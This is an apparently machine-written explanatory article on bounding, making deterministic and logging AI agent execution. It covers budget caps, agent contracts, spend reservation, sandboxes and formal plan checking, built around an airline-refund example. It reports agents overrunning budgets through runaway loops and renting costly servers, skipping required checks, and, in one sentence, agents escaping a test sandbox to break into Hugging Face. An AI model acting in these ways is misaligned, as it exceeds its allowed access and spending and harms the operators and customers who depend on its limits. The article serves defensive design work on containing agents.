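# Bounded, deterministic and logged execution as a safety requirement for AI agents

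## What bounded, deterministic and logged execution means

Bounded, deterministic and logged execution is a proposed safety requirement for AI agents. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal by choosing actions in a loop, seeing the result of each action before it chooses the next. It acts through software, so a mistake can delete files, move money or send a message. Under the requirement, an agent's task has to stay within limits fixed in advance, run the same way given the same inputs, and leave a record that other people can review. Different mechanisms provide these three properties, and a system can have any one of them without the other two.

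### The agent loop

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are integers standing for words or pieces of words, and produces more tokens. It cannot cancel a booking by itself. The harness, an ordinary program around the model, builds the model's input, carries out the actions specified in its output and returns the results to the model.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and their arguments, and the user's request. The model responds with either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to do something. In Bolin's example, one call names the tool "shell" and includes a command that prints a project's README file. The harness runs the command, appends the call and the printed file to the prompt,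 and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message without another call. One request can lead to hundreds of calls, and each one lengthens the prompt, so a long run can fill the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can handle at once.

Every effect on the outside world passes through the harness, so the harness is the natural place to limit, check or record what the agent does. However, the harness's code does not specify the sequence of steps. It runs a loop that continues as long as the model's output includes tool calls, and that output determines which tools run, in what order and how often.

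### A cancelled booking

Suppose a customer writes to an airline's AI agent, gives a user number and the reservation number R123, and asks to cancel for a refund because their plans have changed. The setting comes from *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark in which an agent handles bookings, cancellations and refunds under a written airline policy. Under that policy, the agent must make one tool call at a time and get an explicit yes from the customer before changing a booking. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reproduces the cancellation rules from the benchmark's predecessor, τ-bench. The agent needs the user number, the reservation number and the reason for cancelling. A customer can cancel any booking within 24 hours of making it, but the agent cannot cancel a trip once the customer has flown part of it. The refund goes to the original payment method in five to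 seven business days.

None of the fourteen airline tools that *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists for the benchmark issues a refund on its own, so the example adds a refund tool to make the movement of money visible. The example also borrows a rule from *Soteria* (2026), a system that verifies an agent's plans before they run. Under this rule, the agent can cancel a reservation only after a "not flown" check on that same reservation returns true. A correct run then looks like this.

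| Event | Action and arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_reservation_details` (R123) | one passenger, 420 dollars, paid by card, booked five hours ago |
| 2 | `check_not_flown` (R123) | true |
| 3 | question to the customer: cancel R123 and refund 420 dollars to the card? | yes |
| 4 | `cancel_reservation` (R123, change of plan) | cancelled |
| 5 | `issue_refund` (R123, 420 dollars, original card) | accepted |
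| 6 | closing message: the refund will arrive in five to seven business days | run ends |

This sequence of events is the run's trace. The booking system does not enforce the order. According to the airline rules, the API (the interface through which the agent reaches the booking system) does not check whether a cancellation is allowed, so a cancellation would go through even without event 2. Event 6 also does not prove that events 4 and 5 worked. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from the AI company Anthropic, explains that when an agent announces a flight booking in its last message, the booking counts only if the reservation exists in the database.

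### Three definitions, and how they come apart

Execution is bounded when it stays within limits fixed in advance on steps, time, spending, tools and effects. For the cancellation, the airline might allow ten tool calls, two minutes, the four tools in the table, changes only to reservation R123, and refunds of up to 500 dollars. These limits must be enforced during the run. Anthropic's guide contains a sample test for a refund agent that sets a maximum refund of 100 dollars and a maximum of ten turns, but the test grades a run that has already ended. In live service, such a check would detect an excessive refund only after the money had been sent.

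Execution is deterministic when the same inputs always give the same outputs. This definition is meaningful only after someone specifies which part of the system and which inputs it covers. Determinism is also a weaker property than everyday use of the word suggests, since a deterministic program can still surprise the people who run it when it receives an input nobody has tried.

Execution is logged when the system stores the trace as an audit log, so that someone other than the agent can review it. A trace that the harness discards at the end of the run does not count, and neither does the agent's closing summary.

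Now suppose the airline enforces its limits, keeps no log, and uses a model whose output varies. On one run, the agent cancels R123 and refunds 420 dollars. On another, given the same request and facts, it misreads the 24-hour rule and turns the customer down. On a third, it mistakenly refunds 240 dollars. All three runs are bounded, but the limits only cap the worst that can happen. They don't determine which permitted result the customer gets. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75 per cent of attempts gets three in a row right only about 42 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, if the attempts are independent).

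A deterministic run can do a lot of harm. Consider a plain script, with no model in it, that issues a refund, waits ten seconds for an acknowledgement, and issues the refund again if none arrives. If the payment service pays out but has stopped sending acknowledgements, the script will keep refunding the customer every ten seconds until someone stops it. Because the script is deterministic, the fault is easy to reproduce and repair, but fixing it doesn't recover the money already paid out. The script has no bound, and it could be deterministic without keeping a log.

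An agent's execution can be fully logged without being bounded or deterministic. An airline's agent could make three hundred calls, open other customers' reservations, cancel two of them and behave differently on the next attempt, with every call and result in the log. The airline would know what had happened and whom to compensate, but logging would not have prevented any of it.

Each property makes the others easier to use. A cap on steps helps keep the log manageable, and an engineer who wants to repeat a deterministic run needs a log of its inputs.

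### Where determinism can sit

A demand for a "deterministic agent" is ambiguous because a run passes through several parts with different inputs. The model takes a prompt and outputs the next message or tool call, which often varies even when the prompt is the same. Even a model that always gave the same response to the same prompt might respond differently if a customer changed a single word, so making the model deterministic would not ensure that similar customers get similar treatment.

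The harness can be nondeterministic even though it is ordinary code. Bolin reports that when Codex first supported tools supplied by outside programs, a bug made the harness list them in an inconsistent order. Bolin was concerned about repeated computation, since the provider can reuse earlier computation only when the beginning of the prompt is identical. But the bug also meant that the model could receive different text for the same task and the same set of tools.

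In many proposals, the deterministic component is a monitor, a program that checks each proposed tool call and can block it before it runs. An engineer who built an autonomous system for financial markets describes such a design in an O'Reilly article. The model only proposes actions, and fixed code checks each one against a written contract before executing or rejecting it. In the article's example, the agent misreads a decimal separator and proposes to trade 15,500 units of the cryptocurrency ether, worth about $40 million. The code rejects the order because the contract limits each order to $50,000, and it would do so every time, whatever text had led the model to propose the trade.

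In the same example, an order mistakenly placed for 15 ether instead of 1.5 comes to about $39,000 at the implied price and passes the size limit. The contract also sets a minimum confidence of 0.85, but the agent supplies the confidence score as part of its own proposal. The rule is therefore deterministic for a given proposal but not for a given market situation, because the model may give the same trade a score of 0.83 on one run and 0.88 on the next.

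No harness can make the outside world deterministic. Between event 2 and event 4, the flight may leave, or a member of staff may cancel R123 by telephone. The O'Reilly design takes a snapshot of the relevant facts when the agent starts to reason and compares it with the live state just before execution. In the sample settings, the runtime aborts if the price has moved by more than 2 per cent or the snapshot is more than thirty seconds old. This shortens the time between checking and acting but does not eliminate it.

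If an acknowledgement is lost, the caller cannot tell whether the payment went through. The design therefore computes a key from the decision's identifier, the step and the action's parameters, and blocks a second action with the same key. The key leaves out the state of the market, because otherwise a retry ten seconds later, at a new price, would get a new key and pass as a new order. For the booking, such a key would stop the harness from sending event 5 twice, but not from acting on a new decision to refund R123, which would have a new identifier.

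The article recommends placing a model whose outputs can vary inside a deterministic boundary. This is one engineer's design, argued from experience, and it makes execution slower and data formats stricter. The engineer accepts these drawbacks because, in a system that moves capital, a 200-millisecond check does far less harm than a duplicate $50,000 order.

### Where the ideas come from

The demand for bounds is old in safety-critical programming. *The Power of 10* (Holzmann, 2006) proposed ten coding rules, which developers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory were then trying out on mission-critical software. Holzmann complained that most existing guidelines contained well over a hundred rules and had little effect on what programmers did. They also rarely allowed a tool to check compliance, even though reviewing hundreds of thousands of lines of code by hand is infeasible.

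The second of the ten rules requires every loop to have a fixed upper bound that a checking tool can prove without running the program. If the tool cannot prove the bound, the code breaks the rule, even if the loop would always stop. Together with a ban on recursion (functions that call themselves), this prevents runaway code. Holzmann reverses the rule for loops that are meant never to end, such as the one in a process scheduler, where the tool should be able to prove that the loop cannot terminate. Where the number of repetitions depends on the data, the programmer can add an explicit maximum and have the program report an error if the loop exceeds it.

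An agent's loop is of this data-dependent kind, and a counter in the harness would technically satisfy the rule. It would give less protection than in Holzmann's setting, where the other rules also govern the code inside the loop. A single step within the agent's limit may still cancel the wrong reservation.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) applies bounds to the task. It proposes a collection of AI services, each built to deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". This contrasts with the common picture of advanced AI as a single agent with open-ended goals, which would have reason to preserve itself and gather resources whatever its final aim. Drexler argued that a system optimised for a task with a limited time horizon need not have open-ended goals, however intelligent it is, and that pursuing self-preservation or extra resources would only make it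 worse at the service.

Drexler's other argument applies more directly to agents built from language models. People can restrict what goes into a component even when they cannot interpret its workings, and a component cannot pass on information it does not have. For example, an agent with no access to other customers' records cannot leak them. The argument about goals is weaker support for a safety requirement, because Drexler says "need not" rather than "will not" and allows that combinations of well-behaved components could still produce unexpected kinds of problematic behaviour.

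The model for logging is the flight data recorder, which came into use on larger aircraft in 1958. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry an equivalent to continuously record sensor data and relevant internal states. They argued that without this record, investigators cannot discover how and why a robot caused an accident, nobody can establish responsibility, and the public is unlikely to trust robots.

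*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the need with an invented case. A neighbour finds an elderly woman collapsed at home while her care robot, which should have called for help, wanders about the room. The family wants to know whether the robot caused the fall and why it raised no alarm, but they depend entirely on the manufacturer's goodwill for an answer.

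*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, a later draft standard by Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), calls the recorder "ethical" because they think it would be irresponsible to deploy a social robot without one. Under the draft, data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording cannot disturb the robot's operation. This also means the recorder cannot restrain the robot. Its storage is finite, and once it is full, new entries overwrite the oldest, so a long enough run loses its earliest records.

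Determinism has no such precursor among these proposals. Holzmann did not need to emphasise it, because his rules concern programs that people write line by line and that a tool can analyse before anyone runs them. The agent's choice to cancel R123 came from a learned model, whose choices are not written in source code that a tool could examine. What does each of the three properties still guarantee when a learned model chooses the actions?

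## Limits on an agent's steps, time, spending and reach

A limit works without anyone having to predict or explain the model's behaviour. A harness that counts tool calls and stops the loop at ten will do so whether the model has understood the task, misread it or followed instructions that an attacker hid in a web page. The hard parts are choosing what to count and checking it early enough to stop the agent in time.

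### What a limit can count

Besides the limits on steps, time, tools and effects already suggested for cancelling reservation R123, the airline could limit tokens, money and the agent's connections to other systems.

| Limit | Example for R123 | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | ten tool calls | a single call can be very expensive |
| Time | two minutes | a fast loop can do a lot in two minutes |
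| Tokens | 50,000 | purchases outside the model use no tokens |
| Money | 1 dollar of model use | the exact price of a call emerges only afterwards |
| Tools | the four tools the task needs | the agent uses a permitted tool on the wrong facts |
| Isolation | no connection except to the booking system | the barrier has a flaw |
| Effects | changes only to R123, refunds up to 500 dollars | the agent refunds 420 dollars that nobody is owed |

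A limit on one of these quantities can leave another unlimited. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes an agent whose operator asked it to scan a hobbyist network. The agent rented five large servers from Amazon's cloud service and ran up a $6,531 bill in 24 hours, for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894. A cap on the model's tokens would not have covered this spending, because the money went to servers.

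A deadline can also fail to limit spending. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security company Mandiant. A financial-services company had an agent reconciling its accounts. The agent hit a corrupted value, its formatting tool failed, and it kept trying to repair the record, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour. The bill was about $50,000, and no attacker was involved. The account is third-hand, but by its figures each call cost roughly $3.30, so a limit of 100 calls would have held the bill to about $330. A one-hour deadline would have saved nothing.

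A time limit also needs a rule for waiting. In the cancellation, the agent has to ask the customer to confirm, and a ten-minute wait for a reply would exceed a two-minute limit. The airline would have to pause the timer during the wait or set a separate limit for it.

### Agent Contracts

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, put most of these limits into one formal object. A contract is a tuple of seven parts, C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ):

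- I specifies the inputs the agent accepts, such as a user number and a reservation number.
- O specifies the form of the output and its minimum quality.
- S lists the skills the agent may use, including its tools.
- R sets a budget for each resource, such as tokens, calls, web searches or dollars.
- T gives the start time and the longest permitted duration.
- Φ holds the conditions for success, each with a weight.
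- Ψ lists the events that end the run whether or not it has succeeded.

The agent is within its contract only if cᵢ(t) ≤ bᵢ for every resource i, where cᵢ(t) is the amount it has consumed by time t and bᵢ is the budget for that resource. Unused budget for one resource cannot be transferred to another, so an agent that has made three of its ten calls but used all its tokens has to stop. Likewise, the time since the start must not exceed the permitted duration.

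A contract begins as a draft, becomes active when the run starts, and ends in exactly one of four states. It is fulfilled if the agent meets the success conditions within its limits, violated if the agent exhausts a resource first, expired if time runs out, and terminated if someone cancels it from outside. An audit log can record the final state to show how the run ended.

The definitions have two weaknesses. The budget condition allows consumption to equal the budget, but a contract becomes "violated" as soon as consumption reaches it. If the tenth of ten permitted calls completes the task, the contract meets the conditions for both "fulfilled" and "violated", and the implementer has to decide which takes priority. The weights in Φ need more care, because a contract counts as fulfilled when the weights of the conditions met add up to a threshold. Suppose the airline gives the cancellation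 a weight of 0.5, the refund 0.4 and the "not flown" check 0.1, with a threshold of 0.9. An agent could then skip the check and still fulfill its contract, so a condition that must never fail does not belong in the weighted sum.

Ye and Tan distinguish soft enforcement from hard enforcement. With soft enforcement, the harness writes the remaining budget into the prompt, and the model may adapt, for example by answering more briefly. With hard enforcement, code outside the model adds up consumption after each action and halts the run when the total reaches a limit. Halting is crude because a run that stops after cancelling a booking but before issuing the refund leaves the customer with neither the booking nor the money. But soft enforcement doesn't guarantee that a run stays within its budget. Ye and Tan cite earlier work in which models often overran tight token budgets stated in their prompts.

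More capable models are not reliably better at predicting how much budget they need. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five frontier agents in four environments. At each step, an agent had to predict a range for the budget it still needed and warn if it was unlikely to finish. Skill at the tasks correlated only weakly with skill at these predictions, at about 0.35.

### What the contracts changed in practice

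In Ye and Tan's main experiment, one agent wrote Python code and a second ran it against tests and either approved it or sent it back. Ye and Tan gave the pair 70 programming problems and ran each problem twice. With a contract, the agents had 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds, and their prompts showed how much of each they had used. Without a contract, they had no token limit, up to six rounds and no information about resources.

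| Average per problem | No contract | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Variance in tokens | 5.29 billion | 10.1 million |
| Rounds | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Model calls | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

Token use fell by 90 per cent and its variance by a factor of 525. Without a contract, the standard deviation was about 73,000 tokens, twice the mean, so much of the total must have come from a few very large runs, which limits are good at preventing.

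The experiment does not show which limit reduced token use, because the contract changed the token cap, the number of rounds and the prompts at once. The average contracted run used about 7 per cent of its 50,000 tokens, so the token cap can rarely have stopped a run. Halving the number of calls accounts for a factor of two in the reduction, and smaller calls account for the remaining factor of five. The calls may have been smaller because short runs build up less text in the prompt, or because agents that could see their budget wrote less.

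The contracts that produced the saving may also have led the agents to solve fewer problems. Of the 70 problems, the contracted agents solved 37 and the others solved 42. Ye and Tan report that this difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but a test with so few problems could easily miss a real loss of that size.

Ye and Tan found a clearer trade-off in another experiment, where they gave an agent 50 logic puzzles under three sets of limits. With 30 seconds and no extended reasoning, it solved 70 per cent and ran out of time on 26 per cent. With 90 seconds and medium reasoning, it solved 86 per cent and ran out of time on 10 per cent. A tight limit on a harmless task mostly produces unfinished work, and operators who see too much of it will be tempted to raise the limit for every task, including dangerous ones.

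### Counting after a call and reserving before it

Ye and Tan also ran a chain of three agents that researched a topic, analysed the findings and wrote a report. In one of the 50 trials, the enforcement code halted an agent that had used 56,000 tokens against a budget of 40,000. They present this as evidence that enforcement works, although the agent had exceeded its budget by 40 per cent before the code stopped it.

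A harness can measure what a call consumed only after the call returns, so a check that compares past spending with the budget can let an agent overspend. Suppose an agent has spent $4.90 of a $5.00 budget. The check allows another call because ten cents remain. If that call costs 60 cents, the total reaches $5.50 before the check blocks the next one. This kind of check therefore limits spending only to the budget plus the cost of one more call. That may be acceptable when calls are cheap, but it is much less so when a single call can read a million tokens.

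*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) instead describes reserving the cost of each call in advance. Before each call, the harness estimates the most the call could cost from the length of the prompt and the maximum length it has set for the answer. If the budget can't cover that amount, the harness doesn't send the call. Otherwise, it subtracts the amount from the budget and sends the call. When the call returns, the harness adds back the difference between the estimate and the actual charge.

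Let rᵢ be the reservation for call i, cᵢ its actual cost and B the budget. The guarantee depends on every estimate being high enough that cᵢ ≤ rᵢ. If so, the sum of the costs is at most the sum of the reservations, which is at most B because the harness never reserves more than it has.

Khan compared this method with five common safeguards on an agent stuck in a retry loop, with a spending cap of two cents. Three limited the number of steps or turns, and the other two tracked spending but checked it after each call. Each of the five went over the cap in all 30 of its runs, and the reserving version never did. Khan points out that these runs used a temperature of zero, which makes the model's output nearly repeatable, so the 30 runs of each safeguard amount to little more than one observation. The reserving version also stayed within its cap in all 160 runs of a separate test with more varied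 output, which is better evidence.

The same work shows that a step limit can be a poor substitute for a spending limit. Across models from three providers, step limits let spending reach as much as 1,395 per cent of the intended amount. The worst results came from a model that wrote long answers.

The software that accompanies *Agent Contracts* can also refuse calls in advance. Khan tested it and a simple Python counter at the two-cent cap, and both stayed within budget. The method therefore doesn't depend on one product, but the programmer has to apply it to every call.

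*Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime system for agents, separates a preliminary check of whether an operation would fit within the budget from a reservation, which sets the amount aside. When agents share a budget, a preliminary check is not enough because another agent may use the remaining amount before the operation starts. If the harness loses contact during a call, the system releases the reservation if it can establish that the call never started. If the outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists, it counts the full reserved amount as used.

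### Dividing a budget between agents

A spending limit can fail when an agent hands parts of a task to other agents. Suppose a main agent has $5.00 left and starts three sub-agents at the same moment, each with $2.00 of work to do. Each sub-agent checks the balance, correctly finds that $5.00 is enough for its own work, and begins. Together they spend $6.00, because none of them recorded its spending before the others checked the balance.

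| Method | What happens | Total spent |
|---|---|---|
| Shared balance, no lock | all three read $5.00 and start | $6.00 |
| Shared balance, reservation under a lock | the first reserves $2.00, the second reserves $2.00, the third finds $1.00 and stops | $4.00 |
| Split into $2.00, $2.00 and $1.00 | two finish, the third cannot start | $4.00 |
| Split equally, $1.66 each | none can start | $0.00 |

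A lock makes the sub-agents take turns, so each one checks the balance and reserves its share before the next can look. Splitting the budget removes the shared balance. The main agent gives each sub-agent its own allowance and deducts it from what remains. As long as each sub-agent stays within its allowance, the total cannot exceed $5.00, regardless of timing. The equal split is safe but useless here, since $1.66 does not cover any of the jobs.

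Ye and Tan state the general rule as a conservation law, under which the agents' total use of each resource must not exceed the whole system's budget for it. They suggest holding back 10 to 15 per cent of the budget for unexpected needs and dividing the rest among the agents, whether equally, by expected difficulty or by negotiation. When an agent finishes under budget, the remainder goes back into a common pool.

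They report no violation of this law in the 50 trials of the research chain, including one in which an agent with an allowance of 40,000 tokens used 56,000. The law they tested there requires only that the agents' allowances add up to no more than the total, and it doesn't cover what the agents consume. If every agent overran its allowance by 40 per cent, the system as a whole would too. Splitting a budget protects it only when another mechanism, such as reservation, holds each agent to its share.

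The code that splits the budget can be wrong. *Concordat* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, deducts each sub-agent's allowance from the agent that delegates the work. An early version accepted negative allowances, so an agent with $5.00 could have given a sub-agent minus $2.00 and been left with $7.00. That version also ignored an exhausted dollar budget. The next release fixed both faults.

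Khan tested the race between sub-agents directly. Three sub-agents started at once, each making one call that cost 23 units (a unit is a thousandth of a cent), against a shared cap of 60. With an unlocked counter, all three went ahead and spent 69 units, in 30 of 30 runs. None of four more careful versions exceeded its cap in any run:

- A counter with a lock, written in Python, admitted one sub-agent and spent 23 units.
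- A version that split the 60 units into three shares of 20 admitted nobody, because it estimated each call at 31 units.
- The same splitting version with a cap of 100 admitted all three and spent 69 units.
- A counter with a lock, written in the programming language Rust, admitted one sub-agent, on a smaller prompt that cost only one unit.

The unlocked counter fails only when three calls together cost more than the cap, so a cap of 69 units or more would have hidden the fault. Khan wrote the faulty code to reproduce a pattern from public bug reports, so the experiment shows how the failure works but does not measure how common it is.

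The splitting version has one advantage over the locks, which is that Rust's compiler, the program that turns source code into a runnable program, checks it automatically. The compiler tracks which part of a program owns each value, and Khan defined a budget as a value that code cannot copy or use after giving it away. If a programmer lets two sub-agents share one budget, the program does not compile. A lock gives the same protection only if the programmer remembers to use it. For a single agent, Khan found that a four-line Python counter with the same estimates did as well as the special type.

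### The price of reserving

A safe estimate has to be high, and Khan's default method reserves 4 to 6 times what calls actually cost. At the high end of that range, an operator with a prepaid account who runs 1,000 sessions a day at an average of $0.50 would have to set aside $3,000 a day for $500 of use.

Reserving money for each task also makes the harness refuse work that it could have paid for. Khan added the method to an existing agent framework and gave it 40 tasks with a total spending cap of five cents. The harness completed 22 tasks, refused 18 and spent 4.04 cents. The remaining 0.96 cents would have covered about five more tasks at the same average cost, but the harness had to reserve roughly 1.04 cents for each one.

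More accurate estimates reduce the waste. One method bases its estimates on earlier calls and typically reserves about twice the actual cost. Another counts the tokens exactly before each call, which brings the reservation close to the actual cost but adds about one to two seconds per call.

The guarantee does not hold for reasoning models. Khan's proof assumes that the provider never bills a call for more output than the maximum the harness has set, but these models produce long intermediate text before the visible answer, and providers charge for it. According to Khan, the usual limit on answer length does not cover this hidden text, which can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer. A harness that reserves budget for a 1,000-token answer could therefore be billed for 20,000 tokens. Some providers offer a separate limit on reasoning, and Khan recommends relying on that limit first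 and using the reservation as a second layer.

The proof also assumes that providers report usage accurately. Khan lists four public bug reports about missing or wrong usage data and simulates the effect. When the reported usage was half the true figure, 666 of 1,000 sessions went over the cap, and when it was a fifth, all of them did. The harness could not detect the overruns because it had only the reported numbers. Comparing those numbers with the provider's actual bill every three calls reduced the overspending considerably but did not eliminate it.

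### How often budgets fail

Khan's main contribution is a catalogue of 63 confirmed cases in which agents overran their budgets between 2023 and 2026. The cases come from 21 open-source projects, and each is based on a public GitHub report. In the most expensive case, one user reported about $2,150 of unintended spending. In another, a user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lost $235 in four days.

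Khan began with agent projects that had at least 1,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and kept those that had a budget setting or a bug report whose title mentioned excessive cost. Searching their bug reports for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop" produced 167 candidates, and 110 met the criteria. These were the 63 confirmed overruns, 28 cases where a project's maintainers admitted that a safeguard was missing, 14 requests for a safeguard and 5 borderline cases. A second person labelled the reports independently and agreed with the first on 89 per cent of them. The two agreed much less about what had caused each overrun.

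The catalogue cannot be used to estimate how common overruns are. Khan chose the projects partly because they had the problem and searched them with words that describe it. People don't file bug reports about runs that stay within budget, the total number of runs is unknown, and closed products are missing. To check whether the search terms had created the pattern, Khan looked at 20 popular agent projects without filtering for cost problems and found candidate cases in 12. This makes it unlikely that overruns are confined to a few careless projects, but the check counted projects rather than runs, and only one person classified the cases.

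Khan also found no case in which a safeguard had prevented an overrun before any user paid, but a collection of complaints would leave out such cases even if safeguards nearly always worked.

Ye and Tan open their paper with the best-known overrun, in which four agents worked on a research task, two of them fell into a loop of asking each other for clarification, and the team received a bill for $47,000 after eleven days. The story is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Ye and Tan cite a November 2025 article by Teja Kusireddy on the website Tech Startups. Goryachev (2026), in *When Two AI Agents Talk to Each Other for Eleven Days*, repeats the story as a real, documented incident. Anhaia, in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, traces it to an earlier post on the blogging site Medium and notes that the Tech Startups version added details about the agents' roles.

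The retellings therefore appear to lead back to a single account. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) summarises it as the experience of GetOnStack, a company that was building a product to prevent such failures, and warns that the account is also a sales pitch. ZenML and Anhaia both give weekly bills of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which total $25,658, and neither explains the other $21,000 of the reported $47,000. The loop itself is plausible, since Khan's catalogue contains many like it, and a cap on messages would have ended it within minutes or hours. The $47,000 figure is best left out of any estimate of losses.

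If a team first learns about a loop from its monthly invoice, it has no working limit at the provider either. Guildwise HQ's *Provider spend caps as the last brake for an AI agent team* (2026) explains that OpenAI's spending alerts only send a message. To block requests, an operator has to switch on a separate hard limit, which takes effect once recorded spending reaches it. Anthropic lets an organisation cap its monthly spending and set lower caps for individual workspaces, and rejects requests beyond them. Khan considers such caps stronger than anything in the harness, because faulty code on the customer's side cannot get around them. However, a monthly cap for a whole company is too coarse to stop one agent from using the entire allowance on the first day.

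### Tools, isolation and effects

A budget limits how much otherwise permissible work an agent can do, but does not authorise any of that work. For example, having nine of its ten calls left does not give an airline agent the right to open another customer's booking. *Agent libOS* makes this separation between budgets and authorisation explicit.

The simplest way to restrict what an agent may do is to list the tools it can use. The harness describes only these tools in the prompt and rejects calls to any others. Rejecting calls is necessary because a model can output the name of a tool that wasn't in the prompt. In an agent contract, this list is part of S. Ye and Tan give the example of a data analysis agent that cannot call a payment service even if the connection exists.

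A list of allowed tools limits an agent only as much as the broadest tool on it does. Each of the four tools for the cancellation does one thing, and the harness can restrict it further by accepting only R123 as the reservation number. A coding agent like Codex, by contrast, has a tool that runs commands in a shell. Even if that is the only tool on its list, the agent can use it to start almost any program on the machine, including one that deletes files or contacts a payment service.

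Isolation limits the damage an agent can do. The operator runs the agent's commands in a sandbox, an environment where the operating system or a virtual machine blocks access to outside files, networks and passwords. The sandbox restricts every command, so it does not need to recognise dangerous ones. A command to delete every file would delete only those in the sandbox, which the operator can restore from a copy.

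A sandbox can fail to contain an agent, either because its software has faults or because the openings that the agent needs for its work give it access to more than the operator expected. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated for a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Isolation also cannot protect anything that the agent has to change. An airline can test its agent on a copy of the booking system, but an agent that cancels real bookings needs access to the real one.

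The airline can cap the agent's effects by setting a maximum for each refund, for all refunds in one run and for all refunds in a day. Such caps are easier to enforce exactly than a cap on tokens, because the tool call includes the amount of the refund. Before issuing a refund of 420 dollars, the harness can reserve exactly that amount, with no safety margin. Sub-agents running at the same time can still exceed a shared cap. If three of them each check a daily total with 500 dollars left and then each refund 420 dollars, the airline pays out 1,260 dollars. Reserving amounts under a lock or giving each sub-agent a separate allowance prevents this.

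A limit on each action is weak without a limit on the total. An agent limited to ten calls per run and 500 dollars per refund could pay out 5,000 dollars in one run, and a customer who wants 1,500 dollars could ask for it in three parts. Limits on a run also reset with each new run. If the agent handles 200 conversations a day and makes the same 500-dollar mistake in each, it can lose 100,000 dollars without exceeding the limit on any refund. A daily limit on total refunds would prevent this, but the agent would also turn away customers with valid claims once it reached that limit, and an attacker could use up the limit on purpose.

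Some harms take only one action, so a cap on the number of actions can't prevent them. An airline's agent can cancel the wrong passenger's only flight home with one call, or send a customer's medical details to a stranger with another. Even if the airline limits the agent to one message per run, that message could contain the medical details.

Even when the size of a run is known, it may not show whether the run is correct. Suppose the customer has already flown the first part of the trip, and the agent skips the "not flown" check, cancels R123 and refunds 420 dollars. The run takes a few seconds and a few calls, uses permitted tools on the right reservation and stays under the maximum refund. A correct run would look almost the same on these measures. To tell the two apart, a check has to use the facts of the booking and what the agent did earlier in the run.

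## Task plans written formally and checked before execution

A program can catch a skipped "not flown" check before the airline pays anything out if it has the agent's plan for the whole task and the rule written as a specification, a statement of permitted behaviour precise enough for a program to check. Mike He and three colleagues at Princeton University and the data company Snowflake built *Soteria*, the source of the "not flown" rule, to check plans this way.

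### Tool contracts and rules about sequences

A tool contract covers a single call. It states a precondition that the inputs must meet and a postcondition that the result will meet. For the refund tool, the precondition might require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and the postcondition might guarantee a confirmation number. *ToolGate* (2026) lets the agent choose only tools whose preconditions currently hold, and it checks each result against the postcondition before the result can affect later steps.

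A contract for the cancellation tool cannot express the "not flown" rule, because the rule concerns two calls. *Soteria* writes rules of this kind as formulas over the trace, where each entry consists of a tool, its arguments and its result:

∀c: Cancel. ∃c′: NotFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation ∧ c′.result = true

The symbols ∀ and ∃ mean "for every" and "there is", and ≺ means "came before". Without the condition on the reservation, a check on R124 would be enough to cancel R123, and without the condition on the result, a check that returned false would be enough.

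Another formula requires a refund amount to derive from an earlier lookup of the same reservation. This stops the agent from inventing an amount, but it doesn't specify what the amount must be. A plan that looked up the price and doubled it would still satisfy the formula, because the doubled figure also derives from the lookup.

### A plan made of states and guards

*Soteria* has a language model write the plan in a small programming language. The plan consists of states joined by transitions, and each transition makes at most one call. A transition can have a guard, a condition that must be true before the run can take that transition. The planner's first attempt at a cancellation looks like this:

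| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| LOOKUP | get the reservation | CHECK_AGE |
| CHECK_AGE | calculate the hours since booking | CHECK_RULES |
| CHECK_RULES | none | DO_CANCEL if hours ≤ 24, otherwise NOT_PERMITTED |
| DO_CANCEL | cancel the reservation | DONE |
| DONE | none | the run ends, task completed |
| NOT_PERMITTED | none | the run ends, request refused |

This plan gives the right result for R123, which the customer booked five hours ago and has not flown. A test on that reservation would not reveal that the plan never checks whether the customer has flown.

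For longer requests, the planner combines sub-plans. "Cancel my reservation and refund me" becomes a short plan that calls one sub-plan for cancelling and another for refunding. The verifier checks each sub-plan separately, then treats it as a single tool with its own contract, so it does not have to recheck the details every time.

### What the three checks prove

The verifier turns the plan and the rules into logical conditions and passes them to Dafny, a program that tries to prove them for every possible value of the variables. For each state s, the verifier builds a formula Σ(s) that describes all the values the variables could have when a run reaches s. A guard adds its condition to the formula, and a tool call adds its postcondition. For example, Σ(DO_CANCEL) includes hours ≤ 24 because a run can reach DO_CANCEL only through the guard with that condition.

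The contract check tests whether Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P holds for every call, where g is the guard on the transition and P is the tool's precondition. If it does, no run that follows the plan can call a tool with inputs the tool's contract forbids.

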